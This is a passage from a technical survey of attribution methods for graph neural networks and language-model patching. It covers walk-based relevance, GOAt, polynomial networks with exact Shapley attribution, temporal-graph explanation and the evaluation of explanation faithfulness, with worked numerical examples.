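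Tanyel and Ayvaz left a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, out of the count after seeing its results. Gemma-2 caps each word score $o$ by computing $\kappa\tanh(o/\kappa)$, which is almost linear for small scores but flattens for large ones. At $o=\kappa$ the slope has fallen to 0.42. The first-order theory predicts the largest effect that patching along any single direction of the state can have. The measured maximum exceeded this prediction in 47 of Gemma's 71 tasks with the cap and in none without it. The cap accounts for most, but not all, of the difference from the other models.

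The error therefore depends on both the size of the patch and the operations downstream of it. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M, the median first-order error was 35% for neurons patched just before their activation function and 4% for those patched just after it, which leaves one fewer nonlinear step downstream. In GPT-2, their estimate of how fast the Hessian changes fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. It did not decline steadily in Gemma-2-2B, so patching a late layer does not guarantee a small error.

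Attention is a major source of error in first-order estimates. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched along directions trained to change the output as much as possible, at 18,221 places inside six small models. At 4,894 of these places, at least one trained direction exceeded the first-order maximum, mostly by changing how much later layers attended to the patched token. Holding all later attention weights fixed removed 58% of the amount by which these directions exceeded whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching itself. An estimate that holds attention fixed may therefore be adequate for a natural swap between two sentences but fail for an optimised patch.

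## Summing over walks without listing them, 2022–2026

GNN-LRP scores one walk at a time, which is too slow for deep networks, but the individual scores are often not needed. A chemist may only want to know how much a nitro group contributes as a whole, which GNN-LRP measures by summing the scores of all walks that stay inside the group. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) computes this sum in a single backward pass.

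### Scoring a whole subgraph

The method works because a walk's score is a product of matrices. Let $T_{JK}$ hold the fractions of relevance that pass from each neuron in node $K$ to each neuron in node $J$ one layer down, as given by the GNN-LRP rule. If a walk visits the nodes $m_0,\dots,m_L$ and starts with relevance $r_{m_L}$ in the top layer, its score is

$$R=\mathbf 1^\top\,T_{m_0m_1}\,T_{m_1m_2}\cdots T_{m_{L-1}m_L}\,r_{m_L},$$

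where the row of ones adds up the neurons of the last node reached. A subgraph $S$ of five nodes can contain $5^{L+1}$ such walks, but their products share most of their factors. The distributive law, $ab+ac=a(b+c)$, allows us to add first and multiply once:

1. Take the relevance of the nodes of $S$ in the top layer and discard the rest.
2. For each node $J$ of $S$ one layer down, add up what it receives from all the nodes of $S$ above: $r_J=\sum_{K\in S}T_{JK}\,r_K$.
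3. Repeat this down to the input, then add up the relevance of all the nodes of $S$.

The three-node chain A–B–C from the introduction has features 1, 0 and 2. With every weight equal to 1, its output is 15. To score the subgraph of A and B, the pass goes as follows:

| Relevance at | A | B | C, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Initial features | 4 | 0 | 4 |

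The subgraph scores 4, the sum of its eight walks. The network would also output 4 for A and B alone, because removing C doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

Xiong and colleagues derived the procedure from an algorithm for random walks. If the matrices contained probabilities, the same steps would give the chance that a walker never leaves $S$. Relevance, unlike a probability, can be negative, but the distributive law holds either way. Implementing the method takes a small change to GNN-LRP's masked backward pass, so that the mask in every layer lets the gradient through all the nodes of $S$ instead of one.

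The time falls from order $|S|^L$ to order $L|S|^2$. The table gives the average times for subgraphs of five nodes. BA-2motif contains synthetic graphs, each with a known five-node pattern. Mutagenicity contains molecules, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences.

| Data and number of layers | Listing the walks | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif, 3 | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| BA-2motif, 5 | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
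| BA-2motif, 7 | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| Mutagenicity, 3 | 4.3 s | 0.027 s |
| Graph-SST2, 3 | 316 s | 0.030 s |

On BA-2motif, adding two layers multiplies the time for listing walks by about 25, as expected with five nodes to choose from at each layer. The number of walks can't explain the 316 seconds that listing took on Graph-SST2, because a five-node subgraph has at most 625 walks through three layers in any of these datasets. Part of the ten-thousandfold speed-up there is probably due to the older program being slow. On graphs of Reddit discussions, listing failed, while the new method took 0.2 seconds.

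The scores are the same as GNN-LRP's, so they are exactly as faithful as before.

### Counting the surroundings

A subgraph may also matter through its effect on the rest of the graph, and the sum above leaves out any walk that steps outside even once. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an important subgraph should have two properties. The network should predict much the same from the subgraph alone as from the full graph, and something very different from the graph without it. To trade one off against the other, they count every walk that visits $S$ at least once, but multiply its score by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each layer it spends outside:

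$$R_{S,\alpha}=\sum_{\text{walks visiting }S}\alpha^{\,\text{layers outside }S}\;R_{\text{walk}} .$$

The backward pass now multiplies the relevance of outside nodes by $\alpha$ instead of discarding it. The result also includes the walks that never enter $S$, so a second pass computes their total, which is multiplied by $\alpha^{L+1}$ and subtracted.

For A and B in the chain, the score is $4+5\alpha+4\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0$ it is 4, the output for the subgraph alone. At $\alpha=1$ it is 13, which is how much the output falls, from 15 to 2, when A and B are removed. As long as no neuron switches, the score at $\alpha=0$ is the output when only the subgraph is kept, and the score at $\alpha=1$ is the drop in output when the subgraph is deleted.

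On BA-2motif, the best setting was close to $\alpha=0$, which makes sense because everything outside the pattern is random. On molecules and sentences, a larger $\alpha$ sometimes ordered the nodes better, in both activation and pruning. With the best $\alpha$ for each method, the walk scores beat GNNExplainer, gradients and class activation maps in six of eight comparisons. But these values were chosen using the test results themselves, and Xiong and colleagues left choosing $\alpha$ in advance to future work.

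### Finding the strongest walks

A sum can't show which route the information took. To find that route, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) replace the sums with maxima in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. This relies on the identity $\max(ab,ac)=a\max(b,c)$, which holds only if $a$ isn't negative.

Their exact algorithm, EMP-neu, therefore works with absolute values and searches for walks between single neurons instead of whole nodes. Starting from the top, it finds the connection from each neuron to the layer above that gives the largest product so far, and records the connection and the product. At the input, it takes the neuron with the largest product and follows the recorded connections back up.

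To find the second-best walk, note that it must part from the best one at some layer. EMP-neu sorts the remaining walks by the layer where they first differ and finds the best walk in each group, reusing the products it has already computed. The winner is the runner-up overall, and splitting its group in the same way yields the third. With $M$ nodes, $N$ neurons per node and $K$ walks to find, the time is of the order of

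$$L M^2N^2 + K L^2 M N .$$

Some of these walks will have negative scores. In a test on molecules, more than half of the walks had positive scores when $\gamma\ge 0.2$, so a user who wants ten positive walks would usually have to find fewer than twenty.

#### The approximate search

Walks between nodes are easier to interpret, but each one's score is a sum over the neuron-level walks inside it, and one can't move a maximum past a sum. The approximate algorithm, AMP-ave, chooses the next node by the total relevance of its neurons. This gives the right answer if a node's neurons all pass their relevance down in similar proportions.

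Otherwise AMP-ave can miss the most relevant walk. Suppose that node K has two neurons, which receive relevance of $(5,0)$ along one partial walk and $(3,3)$ along another. AMP-ave ranks the second higher because its relevances sum to 6 rather than 5. But if node J, one layer down, feeds only K's first neuron, the complete walk through J scores 5 by the first route and 3 by the second. Searching for a larger number of top walks may recover the better one. AMP-ave also keeps the signs, so large positive and negative relevances within a node can cancel and hide a strong walk, as could also happen when GNN-LRP abandoned weak partial walks early.

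Xiong and colleagues checked AMP-ave against exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. AMP-ave found most of the strongest walks for $\gamma\ge0.2$ but did poorly for LRP-0. They call the poor result unimportant because LRP-0 generally explains GNNs badly. But the Taylor expansion justifies the walk scores only for LRP-0 in networks without biases, so the search is reliable mainly for scores that lack this justification.

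#### Tracing an infection

One test simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people. Two per cent carry the infection at the start, and at each of four steps every carrier infects each contact with probability 0.6. A four-layer GNN trained to predict who would be infected at the end was 82.5% accurate, compared with 83.1% for a predictor given the rules of the simulation.

The five strongest walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time, close to the informed predictor's rate. Chains pieced together from integrated-gradients edge scores did clearly worse. The match with the true chain is stronger evidence than a match with a known pattern usually is, because a network that predicts almost as well as possible has probably learned to follow chains of contacts. However, the task suits the method, since an infection chain is a walk with one step per layer.

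| | BA-2motif | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, strongest walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| AMP-ave, 25 walks | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| AMP-ave, 1,000 walks | 2.6 s | 86 s |
| Integrated gradients for edges | 0.12 s | 0.51 s |
| GNNExplainer | 0.37 s | 61 s |
| All walks | 16 s | over $10^{11}$ s |

The last entry is more than 3,000 years. Memory was also a problem at this size, but AMP-ave can work from the activations and weights without storing the propagation matrices. That reduces the storage for one layer from about a billion numbers to a million.

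A short list of positive walks leaves out evidence against the prediction. For the mutagenic molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine, the top ten walks covered the NH₂ group and its carbon ring, which chemists consider responsible for the mutagenicity. The full set of walks also showed that the network treated other carbon atoms as evidence that the molecule was harmless.

### Dividing each product equally

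Scoring each edge requires dividing the walks again. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) writes the network's output as a sum of products and gives each factor in a product an equal share. If one product is $10\,A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$ and all three edges are present, each edge gets $10/3$ from it. An edge's score is the sum of its shares across all products. Matrix multiplication adds up many products at once, so GOAt doesn't have to list them either.

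The products contain node features, trained weights and activation patterns as well as edge weights. An activation pattern is a neuron's output divided by its input, so for a ReLU it is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. If the network has no biases, each product is the LRP-0 score of one neuron-level walk.

#### What the lemma proves

GOAt's central lemma is that the factors of a product contribute equally when each is either present or absent. The proof is that removing any one factor makes the product zero, so the factors are interchangeable. To give each of three factors a share of one third, the shares must also add up to the whole, and the result is then the Shapley value with a reference of zero.

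The lemma is correct, but it only justifies a convention for dividing up the output, and the resulting scores don't necessarily predict the effect of removing an edge. In the two-node network with output $c^2+a^2+4ac$ and both weights equal to 1, GOAt gives the edge a score of $1+2=3$, but removing the edge lowers the output by 5. Integrated gradients from the empty graph also gave the edge 3.

Repeated factors cause a further difficulty. Lu and colleagues first divide a product by its number of distinct variables, so that $a$ and $c$ each get half of $ac^2$. For the calculation, they instead count every occurrence, which gives $a$ only a third. They prove that the two rules agree when the number of nodes is large, because products with repeats then become a negligible fraction of the total. But the proof counts a product for every possible sequence of nodes, as if all nodes were linked to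 one another. Molecules are closer to chains than to fully linked graphs, and on a long chain with self-connections, 7 of the 27 three-step walks from an interior node use some entry of the adjacency matrix twice. This fraction stays the same as the chain grows.

#### Activation patterns

The treatment of activation patterns is harder to defend. GOAt treats them as variables that get their own shares of each product. In a network with three graph convolutions and a two-layer classifier, a product contains four activation patterns, three edge weights and one feature, so half its value goes to the activation patterns. If the features count as constants, as in the experiments, the activation patterns get four sevenths. GOAt then divides each pattern's share equally among all the edges close enough to influence the corresponding neuron.

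The neuron with weights $(2,-1)$, used earlier to compare the LRP rules, is an example. If its two inputs are edges that are both present, its output is $\max(0,\,2-1)=1$. The products are $2Pa_1$ and $-Pa_2$, where $P$ is the activation pattern.

| | First edge | Second edge | Pattern $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the products | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After dividing the pattern's share | 1.25 | −0.25 | – |
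| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | – |
| Fall in output on removal | 1 | −1 | – |

The second edge lowers the neuron's activation, yet it receives half the credit for keeping the neuron active. A third edge with a weight of zero would get a score of 0.17, even though it has no effect on the neuron. The scores still add up to the output, but splitting the credit evenly among nearby edges has the same flaw as the uniform heatmap, on a smaller scale.

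Lu and colleagues argue that, for large graphs, activation patterns can vary independently of the edges in a product, because other parts of the graph could keep a neuron in the same state. But in an explanation of one particular graph, the rest of the graph doesn't change, and the edges determine which neurons are active. The paper describes the equal split as an approximation, since the nonlinearity makes the exact contributions hard to determine.

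#### How well the scores did

The main test removes the highest-scoring edges from the input graph and measures how far the predicted probability falls. On BA-2motif and two sets of molecules, Mutagenicity and NCI1, removing the edges GOAt chose lowered a graph convolutional network's predicted probability more than removing those chosen by any of eight other methods, however many edges were removed. RCExplainer, which was designed to do well on this measure, came second. GOAt needs no training and took 0.05 to 0.83 seconds per graph or node, compared with about one to nine minutes for SubgraphX, which searches for subgraphs using Shapley values.

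These results are good for a method that treats activation patterns so crudely, although the test, like node flipping, depends mostly on the ranking. The eight competing methods did not include GNN-LRP or integrated gradients, the two methods GOAt most resembles, so the experiment does not show whether equal division improves on either.

Lu and colleagues also measured stability, the share of graphs that a few recurring explanations cover. For one class of BA-2motif, three explanations covered every graph, and they showed that the network had learned to recognise a house-shaped pattern. However, a method can also be stable because it ignores differences in how the network treated individual graphs.

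### Changing the network to suit the attribution

ReLUs make exact attribution awkward because neurons switch along the way from the reference to the input. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, remove them. Their network, PolyGIN, is a graph isomorphism network with the activation function

$$\sigma(z)=z+\theta z^2,$$

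where training sets $\theta$ separately for each neuron. A fixed rescaling of each feature replaces the usual normalisation, which would involve a division. Every operation is then linear or quadratic, so the class score before the softmax is a polynomial in the node features. Each block at most doubles the degree, and $L$ blocks give a degree of at most $2^L$.

The attribution method, APEX, computes the Aumann–Shapley value, which is the quantity that integrated gradients approximates:

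$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\tau(x-x')\big)\,d\tau .$$

Here $x'$ is the reference. The derivative under the integral is a polynomial in $\tau$ of degree at most $2^L-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature is a rule for choosing where to evaluate a function and how to weight the values. With $m$ points, it integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough to compute the integral exactly.

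With one block, this requires a single gradient, taken halfway between the reference and the input. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ with a reference of zero, the gradient at the halfway point $(1,1.5)$ is $(1.5,1)$. Multiplying it by the inputs gives $(3,3)$, which is exactly the Aumann–Shapley value. Feng and colleagues used four blocks, which require eight gradients, and the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output shrank to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

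#### Accuracy and explanations

| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | Training epochs, GIN and PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.3% | 96.4% | 4,000 and 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.9% | 89.9% | 500 and 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.6% | 84.3% | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 20 and 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.8% | 81.0% | 100 and 800 |

PolyGIN loses less than one percentage point on any dataset, but it trained for two to eight times as many epochs on three of the five.

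APEX also did better than five other explainers at finding nodes whose removal changes the prediction and nodes that are sufficient to preserve it. However, the main comparison apparently ran APEX on PolyGIN and the other methods on an ordinary GIN, which would mean they were explaining different networks. When Feng and colleagues ran all the methods on PolyGIN, ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points scored almost the same as APEX, which they note is expected because both compute the same quantity. Computing it exactly therefore did little to improve these explanations. The advantage of APEX is that it needs eight gradients instead of 50 and avoids having to check whether 50 were enough.

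#### What the polynomial network gives up

A trained network that uses ReLU, attention or batch normalisation would have to be replaced with a PolyGIN, and the explanation would apply to the PolyGIN rather than the original network. The method can't explain even a PolyGIN's class probabilities, because the softmax isn't a polynomial.

Gradient × input is a simpler option in the common case of a ReLU network without biases. The gradient is constant along the line from the input to zero, so gradient × input equals the Aumann–Shapley value for a zero reference. Feng and colleagues credit Hesse and colleagues with an exact method of this kind, which takes one forward and one backward pass. APEX also handles other references and non-homogeneous networks.

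A polynomial of high degree can also behave badly far from the training data. With four blocks the degree can reach 16, so doubling every feature could multiply the leading terms by 65,536. The learned rescaling helps in practice but does not guarantee good behavior. The number of gradients also doubles with each additional block, so ten blocks would need 512.

APEX attributes the output to node features, not to edges. The same idea should work for edges, since a PolyGIN is also a polynomial in the edge weights. Each block raises the degree in these weights by one and then doubles it, so the degree is at most 30 after four blocks, and 15 points would be enough to compute the integral exactly. But even an exact integral would have the other drawbacks of integrated gradients for edges.

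### Following events through time

In a temporal graph, the edges are events with dates, such as one user messaging another. A temporal graph network keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it whenever the node takes part in an event. Earlier explanation methods held the final memories fixed, so they could not attribute predictions to the events that had shaped those memories.

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to these networks. Its method, MemExplainer, first divides the output among recent neighbouring events and the memories of the nodes involved. It then traces each memory's relevance back through past updates and assigns it to the events that caused them, so that the scores of all events add up to the output. The updates contain gates that control how much of the old memory is kept. MemExplainer treats these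 gates as constants, so an event that affected the output only by opening or closing a gate receives no relevance.

On nine datasets, the events that MemExplainer selected reproduced the original prediction more closely than those selected by four other methods. The tasks were predicting links, node properties and human actions in videos. MemExplainer's advantage over the second-best method was statistically significant in 77% of cases measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in 74% measured by the change in probability. The first measure favours MemExplainer somewhat, because it chooses events by minimising an estimate of that divergence.

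On two datasets, the results improved over the first few steps back and then got worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of events to choose from. Tracing further back also takes more time, because each update depends on the memories of both nodes in the event, so the tree of past updates can double at each step. They limit the tree to five steps in the main experiments, and ten steps took up to six seconds. Many branches of the tree lead to the same earlier memory, so adding up their relevance there before going further back, as the subgraph method does at each layer, should avoid much of the growth.

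## How well graph attributions predict the effect of removing edges, 2021–2026

An edge score is useful if it predicts what the network would do without the edge. It should at least do this better than a random score. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) compared seven explanation methods with random masks on nine datasets, and some did only slightly better than the masks.

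### Random edges as a baseline

An explanation in this study is a mask that keeps some of a node's features or edges and deletes the rest. To measure its unfaithfulness, Agarwal and colleagues make several copies of the node, adding noise to its features and rewiring a few of its edges. They then average how much the mask changes the class probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal K}\big\|f(\mathcal G_{u'})-f(t(E_u,\mathcal G_{u'}))\big\|_2 .$$

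The set $\mathcal K$ contains the node $u$ and its copies, $\mathcal G_{u'}$ is the graph around copy $u'$, and $t$ applies the mask $E_u$. A value of zero means that what the mask keeps is always enough to reproduce the full prediction. (Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the error in predicting changes of the output.)

They prove that this average never exceeds

$$\gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal K|}{|\mathcal K|}\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

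Here $\Delta$ is the change in the node's internal features when the mask deletes what it marks as unimportant. The constant $\gamma$ is the product of the sizes of the network's weights and the steepest slopes of its activation functions. Small weights therefore guarantee low unfaithfulness for any mask, including a random one. On a graph of German bank customers, the bound held for all the methods, and their ranking by the bound agreed fairly well with their ranking by measured unfaithfulness (rank correlation 0.72).

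The table shows the measured unfaithfulness of random edges and of three methods that learn masks. Every mask kept the top 25%.

| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Recidivism | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Cora | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.112 | 0.023 |
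| Citeseer | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.129 | 0.170 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.338 | 0.586 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets, but their tables show this only for Recidivism and the molecule dataset MUTAG. On MUTAG, random edges scored 0.022 and the next best method scored 0.086. Still, GNNExplainer scored within 0.003 of random edges on all eight node-classification datasets, a poor result for such a widely used method.

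The test may be part of the explanation. It only measures whether the remaining edges are enough to preserve the model's output, and often almost any edges are. If a node averages the features of four identical neighbours, keeping any one of them leaves the output unchanged, so a random choice is perfectly faithful. On Cora, deleting three quarters of the edges at random changed the class probabilities by only 0.004, so an explainer could hardly do better. On Ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, there was much more room for improvement, and PGExplainer did better than random selection while GNNExplainer did not.

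The study also found that gradients and integrated gradients were often less faithful than random edges. However, it used both methods to score node features, so this result is only weak evidence about edge gradients.

### What GNNExplainer optimises

GNNExplainer is meant to find the subgraph that carries the most information about the network's prediction. Searching all subgraphs would take too long, so it gives each edge a weight $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

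$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y,\Phi(\Omega)\big)+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e+\beta H(\Omega).$$

$\Phi(\Omega)$ is the network's output on the weighted graph. The cross-entropy CE is small when the network gives its original prediction $Y$ a high probability. The second term penalises large explanations. The third is the average entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are one half, so minimising it pushes them towards 0 or 1. The final weights are the edge scores.

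He, Rafiey and colleagues analyzed this procedure for a network with one linear layer and two classes. The output of such a network is the sum of one contribution per edge, and the probability of the predicted class rises with that sum. So the best subgraph keeps every edge with a positive contribution and drops every edge with a negative one.

Suppose four edges contribute 3, 0.1, 0 and $-1$, and these are also the exact effects of removing them. The ideal mask is $(1,1,0,0)$, where the size penalty has removed the third edge. This mask gives the first two edges the same score, although the first matters thirty times as much as the second. It also doesn't distinguish the fourth edge, which is evidence against the prediction, from the third, which has no effect.

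The test used graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network learnt to tell whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with a baseline called Positive Gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target recovers the negative evidence. The first mask minus the second had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, although the task makes this easy because every coloured neighbour presumably counts about the same.

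#### More than one layer

With more layers, the output may not be linear in an edge's weight. He and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. With the other edges held fixed, the best weight for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive for every weight from 0 to 1, because the function rises over the whole range. If the gradient is always negative, the best weight is 0.

The two-node network violates this condition without any ReLU. With a feature of $-0.75$ at B, its output is $a^2-1.5a+1$, where $a$ is the edge weight. The gradient, $2a-1.5$, is positive at $a=1$ but negative below 0.75. Positive Gradients therefore keeps the edge, although removing it raises the output from 0.5 to 1. GNNExplainer's weights start at about one half, where the gradient is negative, so it correctly drops the edge. If the weights started at 0.9, GNNExplainer would keep the edge. The entropy term makes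 the starting weight matter even more, because it has no effect at exactly one half and afterwards pushes each weight further in the direction of its first step.

To see how often the gradient's sign changes, He and colleagues lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. They tested graph convolutional, graph attention and graph isomorphism networks with one to five layers. A small percentage of the gradients changed sign on five node-classification datasets, but almost all did on three graph-classification datasets. Layer normalisation in the graph classifiers may be part of the reason, because it makes the effect of one message depend on all the others.

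He and colleagues say the condition holds surprisingly often, which is fair only for the node tasks. They suggest that GNNExplainer still resembles Positive Gradients on whole graphs because, as the weight falls, more gradients change from positive to negative than from negative to positive. But the gradient also changes from positive to negative in the two-node example, where GNNExplainer does the opposite, so their explanation can hold only if the change happens below the starting weight.

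On a task about infections, GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but this may be weak evidence that the two methods agree. If 70% of the edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge already has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.7}=0.84$ with Positive Gradients. He and colleagues included a full mask among their baselines. The similarity of 0.998 on the coloured graphs is much stronger evidence.

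### One layer at a time

In a linear network, as the two-node example showed, the gradient for one layer's copy of an edge equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer alone. He and colleagues derive this from the fact that every walk from an input feature to the output uses exactly one connection in each layer. For any layer $\ell$, the output is therefore

$$z_v=\sum_{(i,j)}\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}\,C^{(\ell)}(i,j),$$

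where $C^{(\ell)}(i,j)$ is the gradient for the connection and doesn't depend on the weights of that layer. Removing several connections from the same layer lowers the output by the sum of their scores, so the scores satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$.

The result can fail within a single layer if the network uses a ReLU. In the earlier example with a feature of $-2$ at B and a ReLU after each layer, no neuron is active, so every gradient is zero. But removing the edge from the first layer alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so layer-by-layer occlusion gives the edge a score of $-1$ in that layer.

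He and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks on average by assuming that each neuron is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of everything else. The expected output of an $L$-layer network is then $\rho^L$ times that of the same network without ReLUs. But whether a ReLU is active depends on its input, which must be positive. A neuron with an input of $-1$ always outputs 0, whereas the assumption gives it an average output of $-\rho$. The experiments provide better support for the extension than this assumption does. In a four-layer ReLU network, gradients and occlusion remained very similar in every layer.

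#### Searching for the strongest path

The same gradients can score walks. Xiong and colleagues' approximate search, AMP-ave, loses information by averaging over a node's neurons at each step. The algorithm by He and colleagues also moves from the output to the input, but it keeps every neuron's gradient separate, along with the best partial walk to each node. Its running time grows with the number of layers times the number of nodes and edges, so it is fast on large sparse graphs.

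They tested the new algorithm on a network that predicts how many steps separate a person from the nearest infection. The graphs had 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the network was perfectly accurate on the test graph. Among nodes with a single shortest path from an infection, the new algorithm recovered 99.07% of the paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. Both took about eight seconds. The comparison used gradients, which is equivalent to using LRP-0. Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave unreliable in that setting.

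He and colleagues call their algorithm exact. It computes the exact score of the walk it returns, but with three or more layers this walk may not be the strongest, because the algorithm keeps only the partial walk with the largest total at each node. In the example where AMP-ave fails, node K receives relevance of $(3,3)$ along one partial walk and $(5,0)$ along another. The new algorithm also keeps the first, because its total is 6, and discards the second, which would have led to the stronger complete walk. This rarely mattered for infections, as the 99% result shows.

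### Sufficient and necessary edges

An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph leaves the prediction the same, and necessary if changing the explanation itself alters the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' measure and node flipping both test sufficiency. Removing the highest-scoring edges, as in the tests of GOAt, measures necessity.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, give each property a number. Let $p$ be the probability that a random perturbation of the rest of the graph changes the predicted label, and $q$ the probability that a random perturbation of the explanation $R$ changes it. Then

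$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=e^{-p},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-e^{-q}.$$

The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so it is zero if either score is zero. Azzolin and colleagues state that the necessity score is 1 when every perturbation changes the label, but their formula gives a maximum of $1-1/e$, about 0.63. Faithfulness can therefore be at most 0.77.

#### Why a minimal explanation can score zero

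If a classifier outputs yes for any graph with at least one edge, the smallest subgraph of a triangle that still gets a yes is a single edge. That edge is perfectly sufficient, because the output stays yes whatever happens to the other two edges. But removing it leaves the output unchanged, so its necessity is zero, and therefore its faithfulness is too.

Here the prediction changes only when all three edges of the triangle are removed. If the perturbations delete each edge with probability one half, this happens one time in eight, which gives a necessity of 0.12 and a faithfulness of 0.21. The best explanation scores poorly because the graph contains so much redundant evidence. Occlusion has the same problem because removing any one edge of the triangle has no effect.

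Azzolin and colleagues generalise this using prime implicants. A prime implicant is a smallest possible part of the graph that guarantees the label no matter how much of the rest one adds back. Each edge of the triangle is a prime implicant. An explanation is fully sufficient exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and has nonzero necessity exactly when it overlaps every prime implicant. If a molecule contains two toxic groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, an explanation that highlights only one of them is sufficient but not necessary.

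Small explanations can also fail to show what the classifier does. A second classifier, which answers yes if no node is isolated, has the same minimal explanations as the classifier above whenever the two give the same answer. For a graph with two linked nodes and one isolated node, the second classifier answers no because of the isolated node. But any single node, taken alone, also gets a no, so each of the three nodes counts as a minimal explanation.

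This matters for networks that select a subgraph and classify only that. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, with perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing selection, the usual training objectives for such networks are lowest exactly when the explanations are minimal. GNNExplainer's size penalty also favors small explanations. Whether the zero score is a fault depends on what the user wants. A single edge is enough for someone who wants one adequate reason for the prediction, but changing the prediction requires knowing about all such edges.

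### When the pruned graph is unlike the training data

A network trained on whole molecules has probably never received three disconnected atoms as input, so its output for them may have little to do with why it classified the whole molecule as toxic. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that explanation subgraphs can fall outside the training distribution and make the usual scores for sufficiency and necessity ineffective.

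Running the network on the pruned graph shows what it outputs for that graph, however unusual the graph is. But the change in output may not measure how much evidence the removed edges contained, because part of the change may come from the pruned graph being unlike the graphs the network was trained on. The test can't separate the two effects.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, list several remedies for the network's unfamiliarity with pruned graphs. GInX-Eval retrains the network on pruned graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity randomise the removals or fine-tune the network. Retraining makes the pruned graphs familiar, but it tests a different network, which may have learnt to use evidence that the original ignored. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* does not change the network and samples subgraphs by random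 edits. To test sufficiency, it keeps the explanation and a random part of the rest of the graph, so most of the test graphs are less extreme than the explanation alone. However, a useless explanation can pass if the random part contains enough evidence.

Feng and colleagues evaluate APEX with the standard edge-removal test, but use the scores only to compare methods under the same removal procedure. This is sensible if the mismatch between the reduced graphs and the training data affects all methods' scores equally. It may not, since removing scattered edges leaves a graph less like the training data than removing a connected group of the same size does.

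#### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Even on familiar graphs, the effect of removing an edge depends on how one removes it. Suppose a node averages three messages with values 9, 3 and 3, which gives 5. Deleting the edge that carries the 9 leaves an average of 3. Keeping that edge but setting its message to zero gives $6/3=2$.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal agree if zero messages never change the aggregate and the factor multiplying each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. A GIN that sums its messages meets both conditions, but networks with degree normalisation or attention don't. In the two-node graph, for example, fixed and recomputed degrees gave different results.

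They then ranked edges by integrated gradients computed in two ways, varying either the edge itself or only its message, and tested both rankings with both kinds of removal. They trained networks of two to five layers on nine datasets and removed up to half of the edges, counting each direction separately. For GIN, the two kinds of removal agreed to within $10^{-5}$. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture that they report for the other networks, each ranking produced the larger change in output under the kind of removal it was built for.

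Many papers do not mention how they remove edges, though this can change which method wins a comparison. The common software version of GNNExplainer silences messages, so a test that deletes edges measures something the method did not optimise. In seven of the 11 combinations, GNNExplainer's rankings scored differently when edges were deleted than when messages were silenced. This result is less certain because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often disagreed with each other.

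### Four methods on protein networks

The choice of attribution method matters most when nobody can check its results. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and LRP-$\varepsilon$ on protein interaction networks. All the scores are for nodes, which represent genes.

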